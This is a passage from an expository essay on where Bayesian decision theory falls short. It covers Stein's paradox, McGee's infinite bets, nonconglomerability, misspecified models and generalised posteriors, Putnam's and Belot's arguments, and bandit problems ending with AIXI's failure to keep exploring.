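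Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proves a similar result for an agent that predicts an endless sequence one symbol at a time. The paper measures performance by long-run average relative entropy, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to the true ones. For any set of processes that might be generating the sequence, and any prediction method, some Bayesian agent with a prior over countably many processes from the set does at least as well as that method on every process in the set. The set can be arbitrary, as long as it contains the true process. Because the score is a long-run average, the Bayesian agent may still do worse for a long time at the start.

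### Stein's paradox

In 1956 Charles Stein showed that one of the most common estimates in statistics is inadmissible. Suppose someone wants to estimate ten unknown numbers, which may be unrelated, and measures each one once. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the ten squared errors of the estimates. The obvious estimate is the measurements themselves. Each contributes an average squared error of 1, so the average loss, or risk, is 10 whatever the true values are.

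Stein and Willard James published an explicit improvement in 1961. For d measurements whose squares sum to S, their estimate multiplies every measurement by

1 − (d − 2) / S.

With ten measurements, the factor is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 if the squares sum to 16, and 0.9 if they sum to 80. The risk of this estimate is d − (d − 2)² × E[1/S], where E[1/S] is the average value of 1/S. With three or more measurements, the risk is below d for every set of true values. If all ten true values are zero, E[1/S] is 1/8, so the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. If the squares of the true values sum to 100, the risk is about 9.4. The risk approaches 10 as the true values move further from zero, but never reaches 10.

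The result seems paradoxical because the estimate of one number depends on measurements of unrelated numbers, but only the total loss is sure to improve. Suppose one true value is 10 and the other nine are zero. The average squared error for the first number rises from 1 to about 1.7, and for each of the others it falls to about 0.86. Someone who cares only about the first number would do better to report the raw measurement. Shrinking the measurements towards any fixed set of values, not just zero, beats reporting them unchanged, and the gains are largest when the true values are close to the chosen ones.

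Reporting the raw measurements is the Bayesian answer under a flat prior, which gives equal weight to all regions of equal size. Bayesians have often used this prior to express ignorance. The James–Stein estimate beats the raw measurements in every state and uses the same data, so the comparison meets the conditions for fairness. But the weights of a flat prior add up to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and an agent that uses one is a limiting case of a Bayesian agent.

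Suppose that an agent's prior for each true value is a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. Its best estimate multiplies each measurement by v/(v + 1), which approaches 1 as v grows. If v is 1, the agent halves every measurement. When this prior is correct, the agent's average risk is 5, compared with 6 for the James–Stein estimate and 10 for the raw measurements. The James–Stein estimate comes close without being given v because the measurements contain information about it. It shrinks them by the fraction 8/S, which on average equals 1/(v + 1), the fraction an agent that knew v would use.

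A Bayesian agent that doesn't know v can also start with a prior over it and learn about it from the measurements. In 1971 William Strawderman used this idea to construct proper priors (priors whose probabilities sum to 1) whose estimates beat the raw measurements when there are at least five numbers to estimate. With ten numbers, it is enough to treat every shrinking fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely and to give the true values the matching variance. The resulting estimate dominates the raw measurements, and no other estimate dominates it. An agent could adopt this prior before taking any measurements, so the reply doesn't depend on choosing a prior after seeing the results.

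The James–Stein estimate is itself inadmissible, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi note. When the ten squares sum to less than 8, its factor is negative, which reverses the sign of every measurement. Using a factor of zero in those cases gives a better estimate.

Stein's paradox therefore refutes the flat prior but not Bayesian decision theory. But a proper prior is weak protection. Suppose an agent uses a bell curve with a variance of 10,000 for each true value. No rule dominates its estimate, but when the true values are all zero, its risk is about 9.998 and the James–Stein estimate's risk is 2. The agent does better than James–Stein only when the squares of the true values sum to between about 40,000 and 160,000, and even then by no more than about 0.0004. It is undominated only because of this tiny advantage in states it considers typical. Rougier says Stein's result caused such consternation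 that one might call it "Stein's bombshell". Raw estimates of this kind are still the usual choice in large areas of applied statistics.

### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a series of bets on a fair coin that appears to guarantee a loss for an agent whose probabilities are all correct. The agent's utility must be unbounded, which means there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* gives a version in which someone tosses the coin until it lands tails. The table lists the payoffs of the first four bets in units of utility. A dash means no money changes hands.

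| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Toss 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +3 | – | – | – | +0.25 |
| 2 | – | −4 | +9 | – | – | +0.125 |
| 3 | – | – | −10 | +21 | – | +0.0625 |
| 4 | – | – | – | −22 | +45 | +0.03125 |
| All bets in the endless series | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first bet loses 1 with probability 1/2 and wins 3 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. Each later bet is also favourable, because its prize is more than twice its possible loss and half as likely. Yet an agent that accepts every bet loses 1 overall, no matter which toss is the first to land tails, because its win on each bet is one less than its possible loss on the next. (In the bottom row, the result for toss 5 includes a loss of 46 on the fifth bet.) The agent avoids this loss only if the coin never lands tails, which has probability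 zero. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) shifts the payoffs by one toss so that the agent loses 1 even then.

An agent that accepts only the first ten bets is not guaranteed to lose. It loses 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and wins 3,069 with probability 1/2,048, for an expected gain of almost 0.5. Adding more bets makes the prize larger and less likely. If the agent accepts the endless series, a later bet always cancels the prize. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, explains this as a failure of convergence in mean: the expected values of longer and longer finite series approach +0.5, but the expected value of the endless series is −1.

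### Should utility have an upper limit?

McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units to the agent. On the ninth bet, the agent would risk losing 766 for a prize worth at most 1,000 instead of 1,533. The bet is no longer favourable, so the agent stops after eight bets with an expected gain of about 0.498. Savage's axioms already imply that utility is bounded, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970, so an agent that satisfies all of them is safe from McGee's bets.

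Arntzenius and colleagues object that some coherent preferences require unbounded utility. They imagine a man named Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. These preferences seem coherent. But if a one-in-a-million chance of some number of years is worth more than a dollar to him, that many years must be worth more than a million times as much as one dollar. The same reasoning applies to one in a billion and to every smaller chance, so his utility has no upper bound.

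Yudkowsky also thinks a limit on utility would misrepresent what he values. Near the limit, an agent would refuse to give up a tiny amount of probability for an incomparably better outcome. He adds that a limit doesn't solve every problem of this type. Suppose utility cannot exceed 1, and someone offers the agent 0.5 today, 0.75 if it waits until tomorrow, 0.875 if it waits another day, and so on. Each delay looks worthwhile, but an agent that always waits never gets anything. This second objection is weaker, because an agent that discounts rewards by a fixed percentage for each day of delay will eventually collect.

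One commenter on *Trust in Bayes* defended McGee. He said that with bounded utility, the value of a series of bets equals the sum of their separate values, so an agent can safely decide on each bet by its expected value. He argued that if Yudkowsky gives up the bound, he must either stop choosing by expected utility or accept a guaranteed loss as rational. Yudkowsky answered that he would keep his preferences and would not assume that a good decision in the infinite case resembles good decisions in finite cases.

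### When there is no best plan

Arntzenius and colleagues trace the trouble to the step from "each bet is favourable" to "accept them all". In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve eat as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since one piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, but if she follows it for all of them, she takes the whole apple and is expelled, which is worse for her than taking nothing.

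With finitely many options, at least one complete plan is best, and a best plan must include every choice that is better whatever else the agent does. Eve has no best plan, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. Similarly, accepting none of McGee's bets is better than accepting all of them, accepting some finite number is better still, and there is always a better finite number. Some selections can't be ranked. The odd-numbered bets alone, for example, have no well-defined expected value, because the running total of their probability-weighted payoffs never converges. An agent that has to choose a complete set of bets at once can pick a large finite number and avoid the guaranteed loss.

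An agent that gets the offers one at a time may not be able to do this. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if it can bind itself, by irrevocably committing to a plan, it should commit to stopping at some point. If it can't, and it believes that its present choice has no influence on its later ones, it should accept every offer, even though it will lose. They say such an agent loses because it can't bind itself, not because it is irrational. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

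The defence also seems too generous when the agents are compared fairly. A rival that stops after ten bets sees the same offers and tosses and has the same choices. It never finishes with less than the agent that accepts every bet, and it finishes with more whenever the first ten tosses are heads. An agent that declines every bet finishes ahead of the one that accepts them all by 1 in every case. So McGee's bets defeat an agent that has unbounded utility, chooses one bet at a time and faces an endless series of offers, but they don't defeat a Bayesian agent that chooses a whole policy at the start, although that agent has no best policy to choose.

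*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which a series of apparently sound choices converges on a choice far worse than the series seemed to be approaching. Arntzenius and colleagues give an infinite example that involves no bets or probabilities. In an endless line of friends numbered from 0, friend 1 gives a dollar to friend 0, friend 2 gives two dollars to friend 1, and so on, and everyone finishes a dollar richer. This suggests that the oddity in McGee's example comes from infinity and would also arise under other theories of choice.

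### Infinities as limits

The physicist E. T. Jaynes rejected the setup of such examples because he held that an infinite set has a clear meaning in probability theory only as the limit of a specified sequence of finite sets. On this view, McGee can use ten bets or a million, but not an endless series whose value differs from the limit of the finite ones. Yudkowsky mostly agrees, but he accepts that he might live in a universe with infinite games and would then have to deal with them.

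*Trust in Bayes* uses a puzzle about averages to illustrate Jaynes's concern. If a coin toss decides whether someone rolls a four-sided or a ten-sided die, the overall chance of rolling a 1 must lie between 1/10 and 1/4, the chances with the two dice. An agent's probabilities are nonconglomerable if they break this rule, so that its probability for some event lies outside the range of the probabilities it would have after learning which of several possibilities is true.

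Suppose we pick a cell at random from a grid with five columns and seven rows. The probability that its column number is smaller than its row number is 4/7. This probability ranges from 0 to 1 across the rows and from 2/7 to 6/7 across the columns, so the overall figure lies within both ranges. If the grid is instead infinite in both directions and every cell is equally likely, the probability is 0 in every row, because only finitely many of the row's infinitely many cells have a column number smaller than the row number. But it is 1 in every column, because all but finitely many of the column's cells have a row number larger than the column number. To lie within both ranges, the overall probability would have to be both 0 and 1.

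A bookmaker can make an agent with these probabilities lose money. Suppose the agent's overall probability is one half, so that it will pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the column number is smaller. The bookmaker sells it this ticket and then tells it the row. Whatever the row is, the agent now thinks the ticket is worthless and will give it back for nothing, so it has lost $50.

Jaynes answers by asking how the grid became infinite. If it grows as a square, the probability approaches 1/2. If it always has twice as many rows as columns, the probability approaches 3/4, and with twice as many columns as rows, it approaches 1/4. The conflict appears only when we call the grid infinite without saying how it grew.

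Another way to exclude the infinite grid is to require countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. If every cell in the grid is equally likely, each must have a probability that is zero or infinitely small, and such probabilities cannot add up to 1 in the ordinary way. But Arntzenius and colleagues show that countable additivity doesn't prevent every such loss. If a dart can land at any of uncountably many points on a board, an agent whose probabilities are countably additive can still be nonconglomerable, provided it has probabilities conditional on events of probability zero.

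Lopez-Wild accepts infinite collections of bets but wants to restrict which ones count as evidence of irrationality. He cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman that a series of bets cannot guarantee a loss for an agent with countably additive probabilities if the running totals always stay within a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't cover McGee's bets because their prizes grow without limit. Van Rooyen argues that finite sets are enough for studying decisions by digital computers, which have finitely many states. Any real bookmaker also has a fixed amount of money. If McGee's bookmaker has only $1,000, he can cover the prizes on the first eight bets but not the ninth. An agent that values each dollar equally would accept all eight and expect to gain about 50 cents, although it would lose a dollar 255 times out of 256.

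## What happens when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

The complete class theorem compares rules across a list of states, so it guarantees nothing about a state that is missing from the list. An agent is misspecified if its prior gives no weight to the process that generates its observations. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that collecting more data generally doesn't solve this problem. By contrast, if the model is correct, the influence of a badly chosen prior over its parameters usually fades as data accumulate.

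### The hypothesis nearest the truth

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 40% of the time. The agent starts with a probability of one half for each. As it watches the tosses, its posterior shifts towards the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy from the truth. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q, the relative entropy is

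D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero if Q equals P, and it is large if Q gives a low probability to something that often happens. The 90% hypothesis has a relative entropy of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. The 40% hypothesis has 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08 nats.

The posterior follows this measure because of how each toss changes the odds. A head is 2.25 times as likely under the 90% hypothesis, while a tail is 6 times as likely under the 40% hypothesis. Ten typical tosses contain six heads and four tails, which together multiply the odds in favour of 40% by 6⁴ / 2.25⁶, or about 10. After 100 typical tosses, the odds are about ten billion to one. On average, each toss increases the logarithm of these odds by the difference between the two relative entropies, which is 0.23 nats here.

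Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses, though it need not converge within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, even with infinitely many parameters.

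If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the agent can become very confident in one of them for no good reason. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are a million to one in favour of 80%. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs more than a third of the time.

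### When the nearest hypothesis gives bad advice

Suppose the agent watching the 60% coin bets on each toss and wins 1 for each correct bet. At first its overall probability of heads is 0.65, so it bets on heads. It switches to tails whenever it is more than 80% confident in the 40% hypothesis, and eventually it bets on tails every time and wins 40% of its bets. A rival that bets on whichever side has come up more often soon settles on heads and wins 60%.

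| Probability of heads | Relative entropy from the truth | Best bet if this were true | Bets it actually wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 nats | Heads | 60% |
| 60% (the truth) | 0 | Heads | 60% |
| 40% | 0.08 nats | Tails | 40% |

The agent settles on the 40% hypothesis because relative entropy is based on scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The 90% hypothesis scores badly because it gives tails a probability of only 10%. But the bets depend only on whether heads is more likely than tails, and the 90% hypothesis is right about that. The posterior doesn't take this into account, because Bayes' theorem produces the same posterior whatever the agent intends to use it for.

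### When the agent misses a good hypothesis

Misspecification can also prevent an agent from finding a hypothesis that would work well. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for an agent that predicts whether a label is 0 or 1. The agent sees infinitely many features and considers one classifier for each, which uses the feature's value as its prediction.

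In one version of the design, a single good classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the others are each wrong 30% of the time. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy 40% of examples, and on the hard examples each does no better than a coin toss. The agent wrongly assumes that the best classifier's errors are equally likely on every example.

After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has about a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of having made no mistakes. But the list is endless, and one of the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so will probably have made none. If the prior falls roughly in inverse proportion to a classifier's place on the list, this lucky classifier has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, and the labels have a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²² if it is the right one. The lucky classifier therefore has a much higher posterior,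 although it will be wrong on 30% of new examples. It will eventually make mistakes as more data arrives, but by then a classifier further down the list will have matched all the labels by chance.

Grünwald and Langford can bring the Bayesian agent's error rate as close as they like to 36% by changing the proportion of hard examples, while the good classifier's error rate stays at 20%. This holds whether the agent uses its most probable classifier or averages over all of them, and even if it starts out 99% confident in the good classifier. If the noise assumption were correct, the agent would find the good classifier given any positive prior probability for it.

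A rival with the same prior and the same examples does find it. This rival gives each classifier a score equal to its error rate so far plus

√((ln(1/prior) + ln m) / 2m),

where m is the number of examples, and picks the classifier with the lowest score. Suppose the good classifier has a prior of one half. After 1,000 examples its score is about 0.26, while the lucky classifier's score is above 0.45 because its prior is so small. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rival's error rate approaches that of the best classifier on the list, for any prior that gives every classifier some weight.

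The Bayesian agent's failure depends partly on how slowly its prior falls. If the prior falls as the inverse square of a classifier's place on the list, the paper's argument no longer produces a gap when the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, though it still does at 5%. The paper also concedes that statisticians have mostly used this way of turning classifiers into probabilities when the classifier's output is graded rather than 0 or 1.

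Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. Their agent predicts a number from up to 50 inputs. The true value is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, and the agent's models include this formula. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally large at every data point. In fact, about half the points are noisy, and at the other half the inputs and the value to predict are all zero.

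These easy points fit the correct formula exactly, yet they shift the posterior towards models with far too many inputs. In simulations averaged over 30 runs, the agent's squared error is about three times that of the best model until it has seen about 100 points. It eventually recovers, but takes much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the noise really is equal everywhere, the agent does very well and the extra inputs make almost no difference.

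The trouble arises because the agent averages the forecasts of many models. The average can be very confident near the easy points, which raises its logarithmic score by more than its poor predictions elsewhere lower it. It therefore scores better than any single model in the prior, although the models in the average predict badly. In one run, after about 90 points, the average led the best single model by a margin to which an agent with a correct prior would have given a probability of less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

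Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that researchers still need to find out whether real data cause the same problem. The example does not show that non-Bayesian methods are generally better, because several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

### Changing the update rule

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the agent learn more slowly. In Bayes' theorem, they raise the likelihood to a power called the learning rate, written η:

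posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

A learning rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and with a rate of 0 the agent never learns. If one hypothesis makes an observation 4 times as likely as another does, then at a rate of 0.5 that observation multiplies the odds by only 2.

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the observations in order and scores how well each hypothesis predicted the next one, weighting the scores by the posterior at the time. It picks the rate with the best total. Because it scores hypotheses separately, a rate doesn't score well just because the predictions of bad hypotheses average out to a good one. In the regression problem, SafeBayes usually picked a rate of about 0.4, and its predictions were far better than those of the ordinary posterior. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than the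 ordinary posterior in the main experiment, and did better in another. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods didn't work, because they tended to pick one close to 1.

A lower learning rate doesn't help the agent betting on the 60% coin, because at any rate above zero it still settles on the 40% hypothesis, only more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that when the nearest hypothesis is a bad guide to the task, we need either a new model or an update based on the task itself. For the coin, we could multiply a hypothesis's weight by, say, e⁻⁰·⁵ each time the bet it recommends loses. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the 90% hypothesis has lost 40 bets and the 40% hypothesis has lost 60. The odds are then about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis, so the agent bets on heads.

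Statisticians call such alternatives generalised posteriors, and some now describe the wider project as "post-Bayesian". *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) introduces a version designed to find the best average of the hypotheses instead of the best single one. If the model is correct, this posterior concentrates on the truth, as an ordinary one does. If the model is wrong in a way that matters, the posterior settles on a lasting mixture of hypotheses, and its long-run predictions are at least as good as those of ordinary and earlier generalised posteriors. For the 60% coin, the best mixture gives a weight of 0.4 to the 90% hypothesis and 0.6 to the 40% hypothesis. Its probability of heads is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is the coin's true probability.

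This guarantee holds only under certain technical conditions, as *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) notes while presenting a faster way to compute these posteriors. It also concerns the quality of forecasts, and better forecasts don't always earn more reward. A mixture can't correct for hypotheses that all err in the same direction. If the agent considered only 30% and 40% chances of heads, it would still bet on tails under every mixture.

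*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) suggests using a predictively oriented posterior as a fallback. A statistician can check a model by simulating data from it and comparing them with the real data, but learns little from a failed check about how to build a better model. The predictively oriented posterior at least provides a usable forecast from the existing model.

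An agent that updates in any of these ways is no longer Bayesian. In the machine game, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its probability for type A from 0.5 to only 0.67 after an "A" signal, instead of to 0.8. A bookmaker who knew this could make a Dutch book against it. The Bayesian agent that bets on tails is coherent, but it loses 60% of its bets even though no bookmaker is trying to exploit it.

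### Can a prior be broad enough?

An obvious response is to give the agent more hypotheses. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that there is a limit to how far this can go. Take any predictor that a computer program could run, and let it predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. Putnam's argument then has four steps:

1. Before each symbol, calculate the predictor's probability that the next one is 1.
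2. If this probability is at least one half, make the next symbol 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and then apply the rule in step 2.
4. The predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence, however long it watches.

For example, suppose a Bayesian agent starts by treating every long-run frequency of 1s as equally likely, and assumes that the symbols are independent. After k ones in n symbols, its probability for another 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It falls to 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. It then returns to 1/2, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. If the agent guesses 1 whenever the probability is 1/2, it is wrong every time, although the pattern is obvious.

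The agent could add alternating sequences to its hypotheses, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that defeats it. The agent's prior gives the first n symbols of that sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it can't give the whole sequence any positive weight. No computable prior gives positive weight to every computable sequence. The procedure always needs slightly more computation than the agent, which cannot simulate an environment that contains its own calculations.

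In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives weight to every computable sequence, with more weight for those that short programs can produce. It avoids Putnam's argument because no program can calculate it exactly, although programs can approximate it from below. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2019 that this doesn't produce a universal learning machine. Predicting with Solomonoff's prior does as well in the long run as any method in the class that programs can approximate from below, but its predictions fall outside that class. If we widen the class to include them, a version of Putnam's construction applies again.

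Putnam's argument applies to any computable predictor, so it doesn't favour non-Bayesian agents. As with Skalse's boxes, the sequence is chosen to defeat a particular method. But the argument does show that an agent running on a real computer can't guarantee that its prior includes the truth, even if the environment is computable.

An agent may fail to learn the truth even when its prior covers it. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a die, an agent will learn their true chances as long as its prior gives some probability to every region around them, however small. With infinitely many outcomes, this is no longer guaranteed. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) recounts a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963. For any true hypothesis and any false one, there is a prior that gives some probability to every region around the truth but leads the agent to become certain of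 the false hypothesis. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gave more natural examples, in which an agent estimates the centre of a set of measurements without knowing the shape of their errors. Some priors avoid the problem, but giving some probability to every region doesn't ensure that an agent has one of them. Unlike the failures Grünwald and Langford describe, these require the exact truth to have a prior probability of zero.

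### Certainty about reaching the truth

Belot himself argues that Bayesian agents are overconfident about their chances of learning the truth. Suppose an agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and has to judge whether the sequence is eventually constant, meaning that from some point on it repeats the same symbol forever. The agent succeeds if its probability for "yes" eventually stays at or above one half when the answer is yes, and below one half when the answer is no.

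Belot considers agents that are open-minded, in the sense that further symbols could always push their probability that the sequence eventually becomes constant to either side of one half. We can make such an agent fail by showing it a long run of 0s until it thinks the sequence will probably stay constant, then an irregular block until it changes its mind. If we keep repeating these two steps, the agent keeps changing its mind forever.

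Belot argues that these sequences are typical in one mathematical sense. If two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of any finite length, the second player can always make the agent fail, whatever the first player does, by adding a block that changes the agent's mind twice. Yet any Bayesian agent with an ordinary, countably additive prior provably gives probability zero to the sequences on which it would fail, so it is certain that it won't see one. Belot concludes that the theory "renders a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

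Any other open-minded method fails on a similarly large set of sequences, so no rival earns more here. The Bayesian agent differs in its confidence, which can affect which bets it accepts. In *Edenic Orgulity*, Belot (2023) imagines a gardener who tosses a coin forever and offers two games. In the first, the player has to work out how often the coin lands heads, and in the second, whether that frequency is a rational number. Winning earns a piece of fruit, and losing has a very unpleasant consequence.

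The first game is safe because guessing the proportion of heads so far is certain to lead to the right answer in the long run. No strategy for the second game is safe for every possible coin. A Bayesian agent will play both games, however severe the finite penalty, because it is certain that its strategy will win, even though it seems reasonable to play only the first. Whether the agent loses depends on how the gardener chose the coin. If he chose it the way the agent's prior assumes, the agent will get its fruit.

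In 2018, Teddy Seidenfeld, Jessi Cisewski and several colleagues objected to Belot's first argument because his notion of a typical sequence leads to extreme beliefs of its own. In the game with two players, the second player can also add ever longer runs of 0s and then of 1s, so that the frequency of 1s never settles down. By Belot's standard, typical sequences therefore have no long-run frequency, and an agent that followed this standard would have to be sure, before seeing any data, that frequencies don't converge. This is a strong objection to the claim that the agent should worry about a set of sequences because it is typical in this sense. It is weaker against the gardener's games, which Belot designed not to rely on that notion.

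Others have proposed changing the theory. Adam Elga showed in 2016 that an agent can doubt its own eventual success if its prior is finitely but not countably additive. Brian Weatherson suggested using a range of priors instead of a single one. Belot accepts that such changes can answer his first argument. But he thinks at least some permissible priors should be computable, and he sees obstacles to computability for priors that are only finitely additive.

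### Did the prior fail, or the theory?

The standard defence is that these agents had bad priors but the theory is sound. This is a fair reply for the 60% coin. Nothing the agent knew ruled out a frequency of 60%, and a Bayesian agent that initially considered every frequency equally likely would have bet on whichever side had come up more often, as the rival did. Anyone could have chosen this prior before the first toss.

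The defence is less convincing for the classification and regression problems. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that someone who looked at their data would probably have chosen a better model. But Grünwald and Langford point out that people often don't know how noise depends on the inputs, and that a prior covering every possibility may be impractical. Some Bayesian methods allow the noise to vary from case to case, but they need a much larger set of hypotheses. When a Bayesian objects that the theory was never meant for misspecified models, Grünwald and Langford answer that people use it with such models all the time.

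Bayes' theorem also doesn't tell an agent when to look for new hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 40% of the time, fewer than one in 20,000 runs of 100 tosses would have 60 or more heads. Such a result should make the agent suspicious, but its posterior only compares the 40% hypothesis with the 90% one, which fits even worse. The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in 1982 that people should modify or replace their prior if an important event happens that the prior gave probability zero. An agent can't follow this advice by conditionalization, which never raises a probability of zero.

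As in the machine game, the defence makes the theory unfalsifiable if its defenders can choose the better prior after seeing who won. To make the theory testable, they would need to specify in advance which priors are reasonable and how an agent should revise its hypotheses when they fit the data badly. Requiring the prior to include the truth isn't enough, because Putnam showed that no computable agent can ensure this in every computable environment.

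A critic should also name the rival in advance. Of the rivals here, Grünwald and Langford's penalised rule has the best claim to have beaten a Bayesian agent fairly. It uses the same prior and examples as the agent, and approaches the best available error rate without any assumption about how the noise depends on the inputs. But a Bayesian agent with a more steeply falling prior could have avoided the loss in their example, and nothing the agent knew beforehand made such a prior unreasonable.

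## Can a Bayesian agent stop exploring too soon?

An agent that bets on a coin sees how it lands whichever side it backs. In many other problems, an agent learns about an option only by choosing it. It then has to divide its time between exploitation, which means taking the option that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying other options in case one is better. Exploring usually reduces the agent's reward now but may increase it later. A Bayesian agent makes this choice like any other, by picking the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, and following that policy sometimes means abandoning the better option permanently.

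### Giving up on a good arm

Statisticians call the simplest problems of this kind bandits, after slot machines. Suppose a machine has two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 every round. The unknown arm pays 1 or 0, and its chance of paying 1 is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent starts out believing that the unknown arm is equally likely to be good or bad. It multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each round of delay, so taking the safe arm forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, and pulling a good arm forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.

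The agent loses no expected reward on its first pull of the unknown arm, because that arm's expected reward is also 0.5. If the pull fails, the probability that the arm is good drops to 0.2. A second pull is still worthwhile, because its value is about 5.11, compared with 5 for the safe arm. If the second pull also fails, the joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for a good arm and 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 for a bad one, so the probability that the arm is good is 1/17.

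A third pull has an expected payment of only 4/17, or about 0.24. Suppose, generously, that it would also reveal the truth about the arm. From the next round on, the agent would then have 8 if the arm was good and 5 from the safe arm if it was bad. The third pull would be worth

4/17 + 0.9 × (1/17 × 8 + 16/17 × 5) ≈ 4.89.

This is less than 5, and a real pull gives less than full information, so the agent takes the safe arm. Pulling the safe arm gives no information about the other arm, so the agent's probability stays at 1/17 and it makes the same choice in every later round.

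The agent's best policy is to leave an arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by two. A good arm fails on both of its first two pulls 4% of the time, and the agent can also quit later, so its total chance of abandoning a good arm is 1/16. A more patient agent abandons good arms less often. With a discount of 0.99, it waits until failures outnumber successes by three, and the chance falls to 1/64. But at any fixed discount below 1, a long enough run of failures will make the agent leave for good.

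A rival agent could pull the unknown arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, whatever has happened, and otherwise pick the arm that looks better. These tests become too rare to affect its long-run average, but they never stop, so it eventually learns whether the arm is good. In the long run it averages 0.8 a round if the arm is good and 0.5 if it is bad. The Bayesian agent matches this, except that one time in 16 it gets stuck at 0.5 when the unknown arm is good.

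Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who can choose between a few prices but doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that a seller who follows the best policy under their prior may never learn the true demand, and may settle permanently on the wrong price. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and colleagues (1991) extended the result to sellers with a wider range of choices.

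### From bandits to all computable environments

The arms of a bandit stay the same whatever the agent does, but a more general environment can change over time, and its observations and rewards can depend on everything the agent has done. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal Bayesian agent for this setting. Its prior extends Solomonoff's from sequences to every environment that a program could simulate. AIXI picks the acts with the highest expected discounted reward. Like Solomonoff's prior, AIXI is not computable.

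AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). This doesn't mean that it does well in each environment.

A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment in some class, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of the best policy. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so past losses don't count. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong version, in which the gap shrinks to zero, from a weak version, in which only its average over time does. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't, because it eventually stops exploring.

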